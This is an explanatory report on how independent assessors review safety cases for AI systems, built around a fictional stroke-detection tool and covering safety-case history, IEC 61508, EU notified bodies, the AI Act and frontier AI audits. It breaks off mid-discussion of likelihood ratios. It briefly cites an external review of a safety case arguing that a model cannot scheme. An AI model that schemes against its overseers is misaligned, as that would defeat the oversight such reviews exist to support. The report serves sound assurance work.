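# Independent verification of safety cases for AI properties that are hard to test

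## What a safety case is and why some properties are hard to test

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms write safety cases, and so do some makers of self-driving vehicles. Under a widely cited definition from a British defence standard, a safety case must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe. The definition appears in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the Ministry of Defence's online guidance.

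The developer usually writes the safety case before a major decision, such as whether to put the system into service. Someone else reviews it, and then a regulator or a company board decides. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes this sequence and adds that the system counts as unsafe until someone has argued convincingly that it is safe.

An independent assessor is a reviewer from outside the development team, who may work for another department, a private firm or a public body. Assessors can check many claims by looking at test results, but no single test can show whether an AI system is fair to different groups of people, or whether a person can override it when it goes wrong.

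### A safety case for a stroke-detection tool

Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI tool on brain scans. The scanner sends each image to the tool, which either flags a suspected stroke or does nothing. A flag moves the scan to the top of the list for the doctor on duty, who reads it and decides on treatment. If the tool misses a stroke, the patient may wait while brain tissue dies. This example and all its figures below are fictional.

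The developer's top claim is that the tool is acceptably safe for flagging suspected strokes on brain scans of adults in this hospital's emergency department, where a doctor reads every scan and decides the treatment. In a safety case, a claim is a statement the developer has to show is true. This one is too broad to check directly, so the developer divides it into three smaller claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Reasoning that links the two |
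|---|---|---|
| The tool is accurate enough | Rates of missed strokes and false alarms on scans that specialists labelled and the developer kept out of training; results from a trial period in which doctors did not see the flags | The test scans resemble those of this hospital's patients, and the error rates are tolerable given the harm a missed stroke does |
| The tool is fair across patient groups | The same error rates, worked out separately by sex, age and ethnicity; the number of strokes in each subgroup; a record of who chose the subgroups and the largest acceptable gap | These are the subgroups most at risk, the permitted gap is defensible, and the numbers are large enough to reveal a bigger one |
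| The doctor can override the tool | A demonstration that the doctor can dismiss a flag and can treat a patient whom the tool did not flag; a study of doctors reading scans on which the tool was wrong; staffing records | Doctors on an ordinary shift notice the tool's errors about as often as doctors in the study did, and early enough to treat the patient |

The right-hand column is the argument. Much of the disagreement between a developer and an assessor is about the argument, since they can accept the same test results and still differ over what follows from them. For large systems, engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with the top claim at the root and the evidence at the leaves.

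Dividing the top claim into sub-claims is a step in the argument that can fail. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) gives the example of an aircraft component that is safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between them. To conclude that the component is safe, someone must also establish that it has no other mode of operation. The safety case for the stroke tool has a similar gap. When a flagged scan jumps the queue, every scan it passes moves down, and a patient with a different emergency may wait longer. All three sub-claims could be true while that patient comes to harm. An assessor who notices this has found a defeater, a specific reason to doubt the case, and the developer must add a fourth sub-claim or explain why the delay does not matter.

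Even in a complete argument of this sort, the evidence makes the claim likely but does not prove it. Rushby observes that engineers have no generally accepted way to measure how strong such an argument is. Evaluating it therefore remains a matter of judgement, which is a large part of why it matters who evaluates it.

The safety case applies only under the conditions stated in its top claim. If the hospital later lets staff start treatment based on a flag alone, before a doctor has read the scan, the safety case no longer covers the hospital's use of the software, even though nobody has changed it.

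### Checklists and test reports

A developer working from a checklist completes each required step and documents it. The standard example is DO-178C, the guidelines for airliner software, which set 71 objectives for the most critical programs in areas such as reviews, tests and records. Rushby says that guidelines of this type essentially specify the evidence and leave out the argument. The committee that drafted DO-178C presumably had reasons for thinking that meeting the 71 objectives makes software safe, but it did not write those reasons down. A company that wants to use a different method must explain why its method is as good, which is difficult when nobody has published the case for the original.

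Checklists are still useful. When Rushby was writing, investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to software that failed to meet its requirements, though they had traced some to faulty requirements. A checklist distils experience, so it works well for systems that resemble earlier ones but is a poor guide to a new kind of system, because nobody has yet had the chance to learn how it fails.

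A test report falls short for a different reason. Suppose the stroke tool found 94 of every 100 strokes in its test set. That is useful evidence for the accuracy sub-claim, but it does not establish whether 94 is enough, whether the test scans came from patients and machines similar to those the tool will be used with, or what happens to the six patients whose strokes it missed. According to Buhl and colleagues, a safety case has to reach a conclusion about risk, so it is not enough to say "we tested with the best available methods", which only describes a process.

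In practice, a developer can fill in a safety case as if it were a form. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft as a warning that making a safety case can become mere paperwork.

### Where safety cases came from

The British nuclear industry began writing safety cases after the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor, and legislation made them compulsory for the industry in 1965. These early documents were narratives about a plant's design. According to Rushby, safety cases began to include an explicit argument in the late 1970s, when Britain was considering an American reactor type that relied on computers for functions including emergency shutdown. The engineers preparing the safety case found no good way to fit the computers into it, so they required an argument explaining how the evidence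 met the safety goals. This argument is the part of a safety case that matters most for AI.

Safety cases spread after an explosion and a series of fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, on 6 July 1988, killing 167 men. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. According to the energy secretary's statement to Parliament on the findings (Hansard, 1990), government inspectors had visited the platform regularly and found deficiencies, and the operator, Occidental, had been successfully prosecuted over some of them. But Cullen thought the inspection system had paid too little attention to how the company managed safety as a whole.

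Cullen's main recommendation was that every operator should write a safety case for each installation, and that no new installation should start work until the regulator had accepted it. He also recommended that regulations mostly set goals and let operators choose how to meet them. The government agreed and made regulations in 1992. *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), by the Health and Safety Executive, which took over offshore safety regulation, gives 30 November 1995 as the end of the transition, after which it was unlawful to operate an installation on the UK continental shelf without an accepted safety case. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reports that Cullen wanted the document primarily to assure the operators themselves, rather than the regulator, that their systems were safe.

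Sujan and colleagues reviewed safety cases in six British industries: nuclear power, petrochemicals, railways, defence, civil aviation and, more recently, cars. Regulators have since extended the method to other areas, including, according to Habli and colleagues, high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. In health care, the US Food and Drug Administration asks for a safety case for infusion pumps, and makers of health software for the English health service must follow the DCB0129 standard. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* lists clinical decision support as a covered system, so the stroke tool would probably need a clinical safety case report before an English hospital could use it.

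The largest recent addition is the first international regulation for driverless vehicles, which a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as built around a safety-case approach. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the safety case, the maker's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

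### Why machine learning leaves no full specification

One reason to rely less on tests is the way developers build these systems. An assessor of conventional software starts from a specification, which sets out what the program should do with any input, and traces each requirement to the code that implements it and to a test that exercises the code. An assessor can't do this for the stroke tool, because nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a stroke looks like. The developer instead collects thousands of past scans, asks specialists to label each one, and adjusts a model until its outputs closely match the labels. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe each label y as the result of applying an unknown function f to an input x, so that y = f(x). Training yields another function, h, that approximates f. A full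 specification would be a description of f, and nobody has one. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, points out that if people could state the right output for every input, they could probably program the task directly and would not need machine learning.

The training data serves as the model's specification. If the model reads medical scans, a mislabelled scan is an error in that specification, and a type of patient missing from the data is a gap. Testing can reveal some of these faults but cannot cover every possible input, since a single frame of high-definition video contains more than six million values. The assessor also cannot safely assume that a model which handles two similar images correctly will handle one that falls between them, because its outputs can change abruptly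 and unpredictably. A programmer can often fix a conventional bug with a local change, but retraining a model to correct one error can alter its behaviour on every input, so the developer has to repeat all the tests.

Adelard concludes that testing alone is very unlikely to give the necessary confidence in an AI component. The consultancy had nuclear plants in mind, where the necessary confidence is very high. A hospital tool might need less because a doctor oversees it, but that depends on the override claim being true.

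### Four reasons a property resists testing

The lack of a specification affects every claim about the stroke tool, including accuracy. Fairness and override are harder to test for four further reasons: there is no agreed threshold, the result depends on people as well as software, failures are too rare to observe, and behaviour changes later. The missing threshold affects fairness most, and the dependence on people affects override most. The other two problems affect both. These four problems need to be distinguished because more testing helps with some of them but not others.

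Some properties are hard to test because there is no agreed threshold for passing. Habli and colleagues describe a satellite system for spotting wildfires that does have one. It must detect 95% of the active fires that its instrument captures, and raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. For fairness, they propose the claim that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are "equitable across all affected stakeholders". Most people would agree with that claim, but it contains no number. Suppose the stroke tool misses 6% of strokes in men and 8% in women. A larger test would measure the gap more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether two percentage points is too much, or whether a gap in false alarms should count equally. Someone with the authority has to decide, and the safety case should record who did and why. Doctors' ability to override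 the tool raises a milder version of the problem. Medicine gives some guidance on how fast a doctor must act, but much less on what share of the tool's mistakes doctors must catch for the safeguard to count as working.

Some properties are hard to test because the result depends on people. An engineer can quickly show that the button for dismissing a flag works, but safety depends on the doctor noticing that the tool is wrong, trusting their own judgement over the tool's, and acting in time. Adelard compares this with the safety driver in a self-driving car, who is useful only if able to recognise unsafe driving and stop the car before a collision. Habli and colleagues note that staff who do not feel safe disagreeing with an AI system are poorly placed to oversee it. The evidence therefore has to come from watching people work, and it may not apply at other hospitals. Fairness also depends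 on people, though to a lesser degree. The developer can calculate error rates for each subgroup from stored scans alone, but the care patients receive depends on both the tool and the doctor. If doctors double-check the tool more carefully for some patients than for others, care can be unequal even when the software's error rates are the same for every subgroup.

**Some failures are too rare to observe in testing.** Under American aviation rules, a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that none is expected in the entire operating life of all aircraft of a type. No test programme could run that long. The stroke tool makes errors far more often, but an assessor who looks at small groups of patients will still find few of them. In a test set with 200 strokes, a subgroup that makes up 5% of the patients contributes about ten. One extra miss then moves the subgroup's miss rate by ten percentage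 points, five times the gap between men and women above. More data does help here, if the developer can get it. Override becomes harder to test as the tool improves, because doctors can catch a missed stroke only when the tool has missed one. If the tool misses 6 strokes in 100, the doctors at a hospital that sees 200 strokes a year have about twelve such chances a year between them. Researchers can create more by planting errors, though doctors who know they are in a study may look harder than they would on an ordinary night shift.

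**Behaviour that changes later.** A test shows only how a system behaves on the day of the test. Some AI systems continue to learn in use, and an assessor would need grounds for believing that every possible change is safe. Adelard considers that infeasible in most cases and largely confines its analysis to models whose training ends before deployment. Freezing the model removes only one source of change. The hospital may buy a new scanner or begin to serve a district with an older population, and a fairness result from last year's patients may no longer hold. Human override can also become less reliable even if the software and the patients stay the same, because a doctor who has seen the tool be right several hundred times in a row has less reason to look closely at a scan it did not flag.

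## Who the independent assessors are and what powers they have

The developer of the stroke tool could hire a consultant to review its safety case and truthfully call that consultant independent. How much the hospital should rely on the review depends on four things it can check separately: who appointed and pays the consultant, what the consultant could inspect, what the consultant knows, and what happens if the consultant objects.

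Payment matters because a consultant who hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient, and a developer has a reason to pick the most lenient consultant available. Access determines which errors the consultant can find. A consultant who sees only a summary table of error rates can check little more than the arithmetic, but one who has the result for every scan can work out error rates for subgroups that the developer did not report, such as women over 80. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside review of the leading AI companies, argues that auditors should be free to set their own measures and criteria instead of confirming the ones a company picked.

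Assessing the stroke tool's safety case requires a stroke specialist, a statistician, a machine-learning engineer and someone who studies how people work with machines. Few people have all of that knowledge, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organisations subcontract or form consortia. Assessors' powers also vary. Some can block a deployment, some advise a regulator who can, and some only give the developer a report. Power and expertise don't always go together. A government inspector who can close a site may know less about machine learning than the consultant the developer hired.

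### Degrees of independence in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as a sensor and valve that shut down an overheating boiler. Engineers who follow it give each safety function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. For a function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, level 1 means that it fails on average on fewer than one demand in ten, and level 4 means that it fails on fewer than one in 10,000.

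The standard also requires someone to judge whether the finished system is functionally safe, and it recognises three degrees of independence. An independent person took no part in the work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it, but may work in the same department. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work. An independent organisation has its own management and resources.

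| Safety integrity level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| 1 | Person |
| 2 | Person, or department if the work is new or complex |
| 3 | Department, or organisation if the work is new or complex |
| 4 | Organisation |

At levels 2 and 3, the stricter option is more appropriate when the developer has little experience with similar designs, or when the design or technology is unusually complex or novel. A team building its first machine-learning component would meet most of these conditions, so at level 3 it would probably need an outside organisation.

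The scale covers organisational separation but not financial independence, so a firm that the developer chose and pays can count as an independent organisation. The required level of independence also rises with the integrity level, which is how reliably a function must prevent physical harm. A difference in missed strokes between men and women has no integrity level, so the standard doesn't specify how independent an assessor of the fairness claim must be.

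### Four arrangements in regulated industries

Industries combine appointment, access, competence and power differently. The table describes British practice for nuclear power and mainly EU rules for the rest.

| Assessor | Who chooses and pays | What the assessor can see | Who vouches for competence | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail: independent safety assessor | The company making the change, such as a new signalling system | Hazard records, the safety case, staff and sites, as the assessment requires | An accreditation body or a national safety authority | None directly. The company may record its disagreement and go ahead, unless the change also needs the authority's permission |
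| Nuclear: the regulator's own inspectors | The regulator chooses; the operator pays the regulator's charges | Inspectors have legal powers to enter sites, obtain documents and question people | The regulator, which also hires outside specialists | Can refuse permission for a stage of work or order a shutdown |
| Medical devices and machinery: notified body | The maker chooses among the bodies designated for its product, and pays | The technical documentation and samples; for medical devices, also unannounced factory visits | A national authority, which designates and monitors the body | Can refuse or withdraw a certificate that the maker needs in order to sell. National authorities order recalls |
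| Road vehicles: approval authority with its technical service | The maker chooses the authority, and pays | Documents and test vehicles, at the technical service's site or the maker's | The approval authority, which designates the technical service | The authority can refuse or withdraw approval. The technical service tests and reports |

The regulated company bears the cost in all four. A nuclear operator cannot choose its examiner, but a maker of medical devices can. To limit shopping around, EU law bars the maker from applying to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment and requires it to tell a new body about any earlier application that it withdrew or that another body refused.

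The rail assessor seems to have the weakest formal powers, but a company that overrules its assessor has to document why, and a regulator or accident investigator can later read those reasons. Nuclear inspectors have the strongest powers, though even they need outside help with new technology, which is presumably why their office commissioned Adelard's study of AI.

### How a notified body examines an AI safety component

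*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written by two trade unionists, describes a hypothetical forklift truck that uses AI to detect an imminent collision and apply the emergency brake. A worker steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system fails to recognise them as a person, and the truck does not brake. Nobody has a record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

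A notified body may have to examine such a component before it reaches the EU market. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, a paper for that year's conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Two of them know the procedure from the applicant's side because they work for ifm electronic, a sensor manufacturer.

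The maker first has to establish whether it needs a notified body. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", a phrase that legislators left undefined. The phrase could cover every component whose behaviour came from training, or only those that continue to learn after sale. On the narrow reading, a forklift maker that froze its model before sale could argue that it needs no notified body. Locherer and colleagues consider it essential to resolve this ambiguity.

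A maker that does need one can choose among three routes. The notified body can approve the maker's quality management system, examine one finished unit, or examine a sample that stands for all the units to come. The sample route, called EU type-examination, suits continuous production:

1. The maker applies to one notified body and submits its technical documentation. This covers how it assessed the risks, what it did about them, its test results and, for a component driven by data, what the component can and cannot do.
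2. The notified body examines the documentation and the sample, known as the type.
3. The notified body issues a certificate, or refuses and gives its reasons.
4. The maker monitors its own production to keep later units the same as the type.
5. The maker signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking and may then sell the component throughout the EU.

After the third step the maker is largely on its own, unless it changes the type in a way that could affect safety.

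AI causes most trouble at the second step. To check a conventional sensor, an assessor might follow a published test, such as whether the sensor detects a black cylinder. An AI model can pass that test by learning to recognise the cylinder, even if it is not very good at recognising people. Locherer and colleagues suggest that the certifying body could build representative test data that the developer has never seen, or supervise the project closely during development. The first option requires the body to collect and label its own warehouse scenes. The second brings the assessor closer to the design decisions it will later judge, and EU rules bar notified bodies from acting as consultants on the products they assess.

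Neither the Machinery Regulation nor the EU's AI Act requires a safety case. A maker can supply a document on every required topic without writing a safety argument. Rushby found much the same with the airliner guidelines. Locherer and colleagues recommend writing a safety case anyway, with claims precise enough to measure and a structure that lets the assessor test each claim and piece of evidence separately, without retesting the whole system. This could save assessors a lot of time, but it is still a proposal. The paper compares the legal requirements with the features of a good argument and reports no certification that used such an argument.

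### Which high-risk AI systems need a notified body

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, education and credit scoring. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs outside assessment under product law. Article 43 determines who carries out the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the legal requirements.

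| Type of system | Who assesses it | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems on the list, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied recognised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and similar products | The assessor that product law requires, who also checks the AI Act's requirements | 2 August 2028 |
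| AI safety components of machinery | A notified body under the Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | AI-specific rules due to apply from 2 August 2028 |

For most of the listed uses, then, no outsider checks the provider's conclusion before the system goes on sale. A program that ranks job applicants can treat groups unfairly without injuring anyone, and its provider decides whether it meets the requirements on data and on human oversight (Article 14). The stroke tool would almost certainly go to a notified body, because it is a medical device. Europe built its system of outside assessors to prevent unsafe products, and an assessor will usually check an unfair AI system only if it could also physically hurt someone.

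Biometric systems are a partial exception. Their providers may assess themselves if they have fully applied either harmonised standards, which are technical standards the EU has recognised as a way of meeting the law, or equivalent specifications from the European Commission. Otherwise, they must use a notified body. Outside assessment may therefore become rarer once the standards are available. When the police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system, a public market surveillance authority replaces the notified body.

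Where the Act does add an outside check to product law, the assessor gets considerable access. Locherer and colleagues list access to the data sets, the right to demand further evidence, access to the model, and retraining if the training data prove inadequate. The assessor can access the model only after exhausting other reasonable means. With access to the stroke tool's data, a notified body could recalculate the error rates for each subgroup.

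The high-risk rules were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them to the dates in the table, the law firm White & Case reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Systems already on the market by the new date are generally exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards, according to *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years.

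The amendments also took machinery out of the main high-risk regime. The legislators' reason, quoted in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, was that applying the machinery and AI rules together might create overlaps. The Commission must now write the AI requirements into machinery law. Ståhl and Romani object that this leaves workers' safeguards uncertain until August 2028. Manufacturers may use AI Act standards in the meantime, but they argue that standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee. But the general safety requirements for machinery apply in full even without AI standards, as EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body, points out. Other products must also wait until the same day in August 2028, so the move deprives workers only of the AI requirements that the Commission leaves out or delivers late.

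Ståhl and Romani also fear that narrowing the term "safety component" further could exclude AI-supported braking. The adopted wording shouldn't do so. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte, the wording generally excludes systems that only support users or improve efficiency, but a system can still qualify if its failure would endanger people.

Harmonised standards would set out what a provider must do and what an assessor should look for, but most are not ready. When the amendments took effect, White & Case noted that many of the standards, guidelines and assessment procedures were still in development. EUROGIP reports that there are no harmonised standards on AI yet under the Machinery Regulation.

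At a meeting of safety engineers in Brussels in October 2025, Mathias Verbeke of KU Leuven said that the draft European standards explain what to do and why but are vague on how to do it. *Seminar* (2026), the SCSC Newsletter's report on the meeting, also records a consensus that clarity might take several years, with estimates of three to four. Three to four years from the meeting would be late 2028 or 2029, after both of the new deadlines. The discussion was informal, but the participants were the kind of people who would have to apply the standards.

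Locherer and colleagues mention a potential shortage of notified bodies for AI safety components, and find that these bodies have no accepted, systematic method for assessing such components. A national authority must assess and designate a body before it can start work. The amendments speed this up by letting a body apply once to work under both the AI Act and product law, and by letting some existing bodies assess high-risk AI while they wait for formal designation. These changes allow more bodies to do the work but don't give them staff who understand machine learning.

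### Frontier AI, where outside review is mostly voluntary

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, face much less outside scrutiny than the forklift maker. Most third-party assessments of these models use only public information and public products, according to Brundage and colleagues. When a company gives an assessor more access, it usually does so under an individually negotiated contract whose terms outsiders rarely see. The company can also substantially influence the assessment's timing and scope and what the assessor publishes.

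Four proposed AI Assurance Levels rank audits by how little the auditor has to take on trust, whereas IEC 61508 ranks assessors by how independent they are of the developer.

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. The proposal recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and takes in risks across the whole company. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
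- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** take still less for granted and are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At AAL-4 an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

Even if the near-term goal is met, a company could still have misled its auditor about something important. A nuclear inspector can also be deceived, but has legal powers to investigate.

British ministers have treated outside assessment partly as an industry to develop. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the AI assurance market, which was worth £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It estimates that this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down. AI assurance here means any work to measure and communicate whether an AI system is trustworthy, including work that developers do on their own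 systems. Independent firms make up a relatively small part of the market, so the number of companies is a poor guide to how many assessors could review a safety case.

The British government also has its own testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI), who examine frontier models before release. AISI cannot compel a company to share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their reviews, and AISI regained access after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

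That month the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked, in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), whether AI companies should decide for themselves if their models need independent safety testing. It answered on 18 November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which names the lack of independent verification of safety claims as one of ten critical gaps in the UK's framework. Two others are the lack of statutory powers to obtain access to models and the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment. Verification is worth little if the verifier can't see the model and nobody has to act on the result. The committee observes that under the voluntary system, nothing guarantees action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

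The committee also holds that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. By that reasoning, an independent assessor should not set the missing threshold for fairness.

### Cost, capture and the shortage of assessors

Outside assessment is expensive, especially for small companies. Locherer and colleagues expect large companies to recover the cost of approved tools and methods by reusing them, while small ones may struggle to afford the tools or the staff. EU lawmakers have responded by simplifying documentation and reducing quality-management duties for smaller firms. White & Case note that many substantive requirements remain, so the relief is mostly in paperwork. Simplified documentation may, however, give the assessors who rely on it less evidence.

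Capture is the risk that assessors come to serve the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, standardise their terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and industry. They also want alternatives to payment by the audited company, and a body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees company auditors. These are sensible proposals, though several co-authors work for organisations that test AI models or certify products, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and would gain from more auditing.

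Government assessors would not depend on fees, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments should be the only source of expertise and capacity. A public body can also be vulnerable to politics, as AISI's 17 days without access show.

Even an honest assessor may examine the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed scheme could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a New York City law on auditing hiring tools that appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Brundage and colleagues address this kind of concern with a broad scope that covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction. Their list has no separate category for fairness, so an auditor could follow the scheme and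 still give fairness little attention.

The shortage of assessors may be the hardest problem to solve quickly, since rushing to add more could lower their quality. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for assurance firms, particularly those working on critical infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify the firms that meet them. The government has also set up an £11 million fund for new assurance technology. AISI has recruited specialists despite paying less than the private sector, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri call its technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. Training and vetting other assessors would add to the work of the people who now test the models.

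## How an assessor examines the argument

The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLMs as Judges* that an assessor may spend weeks extracting the argument from such a document, or comment only on its presentation. Working in a set order helps. The assessor first establishes what the developer is claiming and how bad a failure would be, then examines the inferences and the evidence, and finally judges the remaining risk. Problems found at the start can end the review early. For example, if a claim is too vague to be false, there is little point in weighing the evidence for it.

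### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many developers set out their safety cases in Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), a notation with the same three parts as the stroke tool's table of sub-claims. Adelard, the consultancy that developed the notation, says in its guide *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* that the argument is optional when the approach is straightforward or the readers already understand it.

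In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby proposed a stricter version of the method, partly because they had seen existing safety cases work poorly when applied to machine learning. They allow only five kinds of step between one claim and another or between a claim and its evidence. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), these kinds of step came from an analysis of real safety cases.

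| Step | What it does | Example for the stroke tool |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Divides a claim into parts | The tool is safe because it is accurate and fair and the doctor can override it |
| Concretion | Gives a claim a more precise meaning | "Accurate enough" means missing no more than one stroke in ten |
| Substitution | Moves from a claim about one thing to a claim about an equivalent thing | The tool finds enough strokes in the test scans, so it will find enough at this hospital |
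| Calculation | Works out one value from others | The overall miss rate follows from the rates for men and women and the number of each |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects evidence to the claim it directly supports | The test report shows that the tool missed 6 of 100 strokes |

Each step may also need a side claim, which states why the step is valid. For the decomposition in the table, the side claim would be that inaccuracy, unfairness and failed override are the only ways the tool could harm a patient.

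### The decision, the claim and the system boundary

The assessor begins with the decision the safety case is supposed to support. A hospital needs less evidence to start a trial in which doctors don't see the tool's flags than to use those flags to reorder the queue.

The assessor then checks that the top claim is exact. The stroke tool's claim includes the department, the patients and the doctor's role, but not the software version, how long the claim should hold or what "acceptably safe" means. The claim also needs to define the system's boundary. A claim about only the software leaves out the doctor, but tests of the software alone cannot establish a claim about the software, scanner, queue and doctor together.

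How much evidence the assessor should demand depends on how serious a failure would be. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett and colleagues judge this by three factors used in the car industry: how severe the harm is, how many people or systems are exposed to it, and whether anyone can control it once it begins. A missed stroke can kill, and every patient scanned in the department is exposed. Controllability is harder to judge because it depends on the doctor noticing the tool's mistake. Arguing that the tool needs less scrutiny because the doctor makes failures controllable assumes the override claim, which the assessor has yet to check.

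### Testing each inference

Bloomfield and Rushby want every reasoning step to be deductive, meaning that true sub-claims guarantee the parent claim. In current practice, many steps are inductive, so the sub-claims make the parent claim likely but don't guarantee it. An assessor can look for the gap by assuming all the sub-claims are true and trying to imagine how the parent claim could still be false. For the stroke tool, the assessor would find the patient who waits longer because flagged scans move ahead in the queue.

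The developer can close the gap with another sub-claim or a stronger side claim. If neither is ready, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding the unsupported side claim "something missing here" so that nobody forgets the problem. Some gaps never close completely. For example, nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete, so an argument that works through such a list shows only that the developer knows of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe.

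An assessor examines the step from evidence to claim with the same care. Suppose the tool missed 6 of 100 strokes in the test set, and the hospital needs to know whether it will miss no more than one in ten strokes there. Getting from the test result to the claim about the hospital requires assumptions about patients, scanners and the accuracy of the labels. A developer who cites the test report as direct support for that claim hides these assumptions. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe a published framework for frontier AI in which evidence directly supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. Adelard's guide would permit this for a straightforward step, but few steps are straightforward in a field this new.

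### Looking for defeaters

Defeaters come in two main kinds. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence does not justify the claim, such as the discovery that the test scans came from newer scanners than the hospital owns. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as trial records in which the tool missed a quarter of the strokes in patients over 80. More testing may resolve the objection about scanners, but addressing the missed strokes probably requires a better tool or a narrower claim.

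In Assurance 2.0, a claim can be true, false or "unsupported". An open defeater, meaning an unresolved doubt about a claim, makes that claim unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it. A false sub-claim also makes its parent claim unsupported rather than false. For example, if doctors cannot catch the tool's errors in time, the tool might still be safe because it makes so few, but the developer would have to argue that separately.

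A developer can show that a defeater is mistaken, change the system or the argument to remove it, or accept it as a residual doubt. If the developer and the assessor still disagree, each can write a short argument for its side. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) recommends keeping a record of resolved defeaters, because later reviewers may have the same doubts.

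Assessors may find it hard to know when to stop looking for defeaters. One approach is to count how many the developer has resolved. Resolving 18 of 20 gives a score of 18|20, called a Baconian probability. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that the method does not define how much each resolved defeater should raise confidence. A developer could also improve the score by listing and resolving trivial defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby would stop when no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. This is a better target, but the assessor must still judge which doubts are credible.

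### Weighing evidence with a likelihood ratio

A passed test is strong evidence for a claim only if the system would probably have failed the test had the claim been false. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

likelihood ratio = P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

Here P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence E if the claim C is true, and P(E | not C) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence gives no reason to raise or lower confidence in the claim. I. J. Good used the logarithm of this ratio to measure weight of evidence, an idea from his codebreaking work with Alan Turing in the Second World War.

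Suppose the claim is that the stroke tool misses no more than one stroke in ten at this hospital. The evidence is that the tool met this target on the developer's test scans, which came from other hospitals. The assessor judges that the tool would have a 90% chance of passing that test if the claim were true. If the claim were false, the tool might still have a 30% chance of passing, since patients at the other hospitals may have been easier to diagnose. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3.

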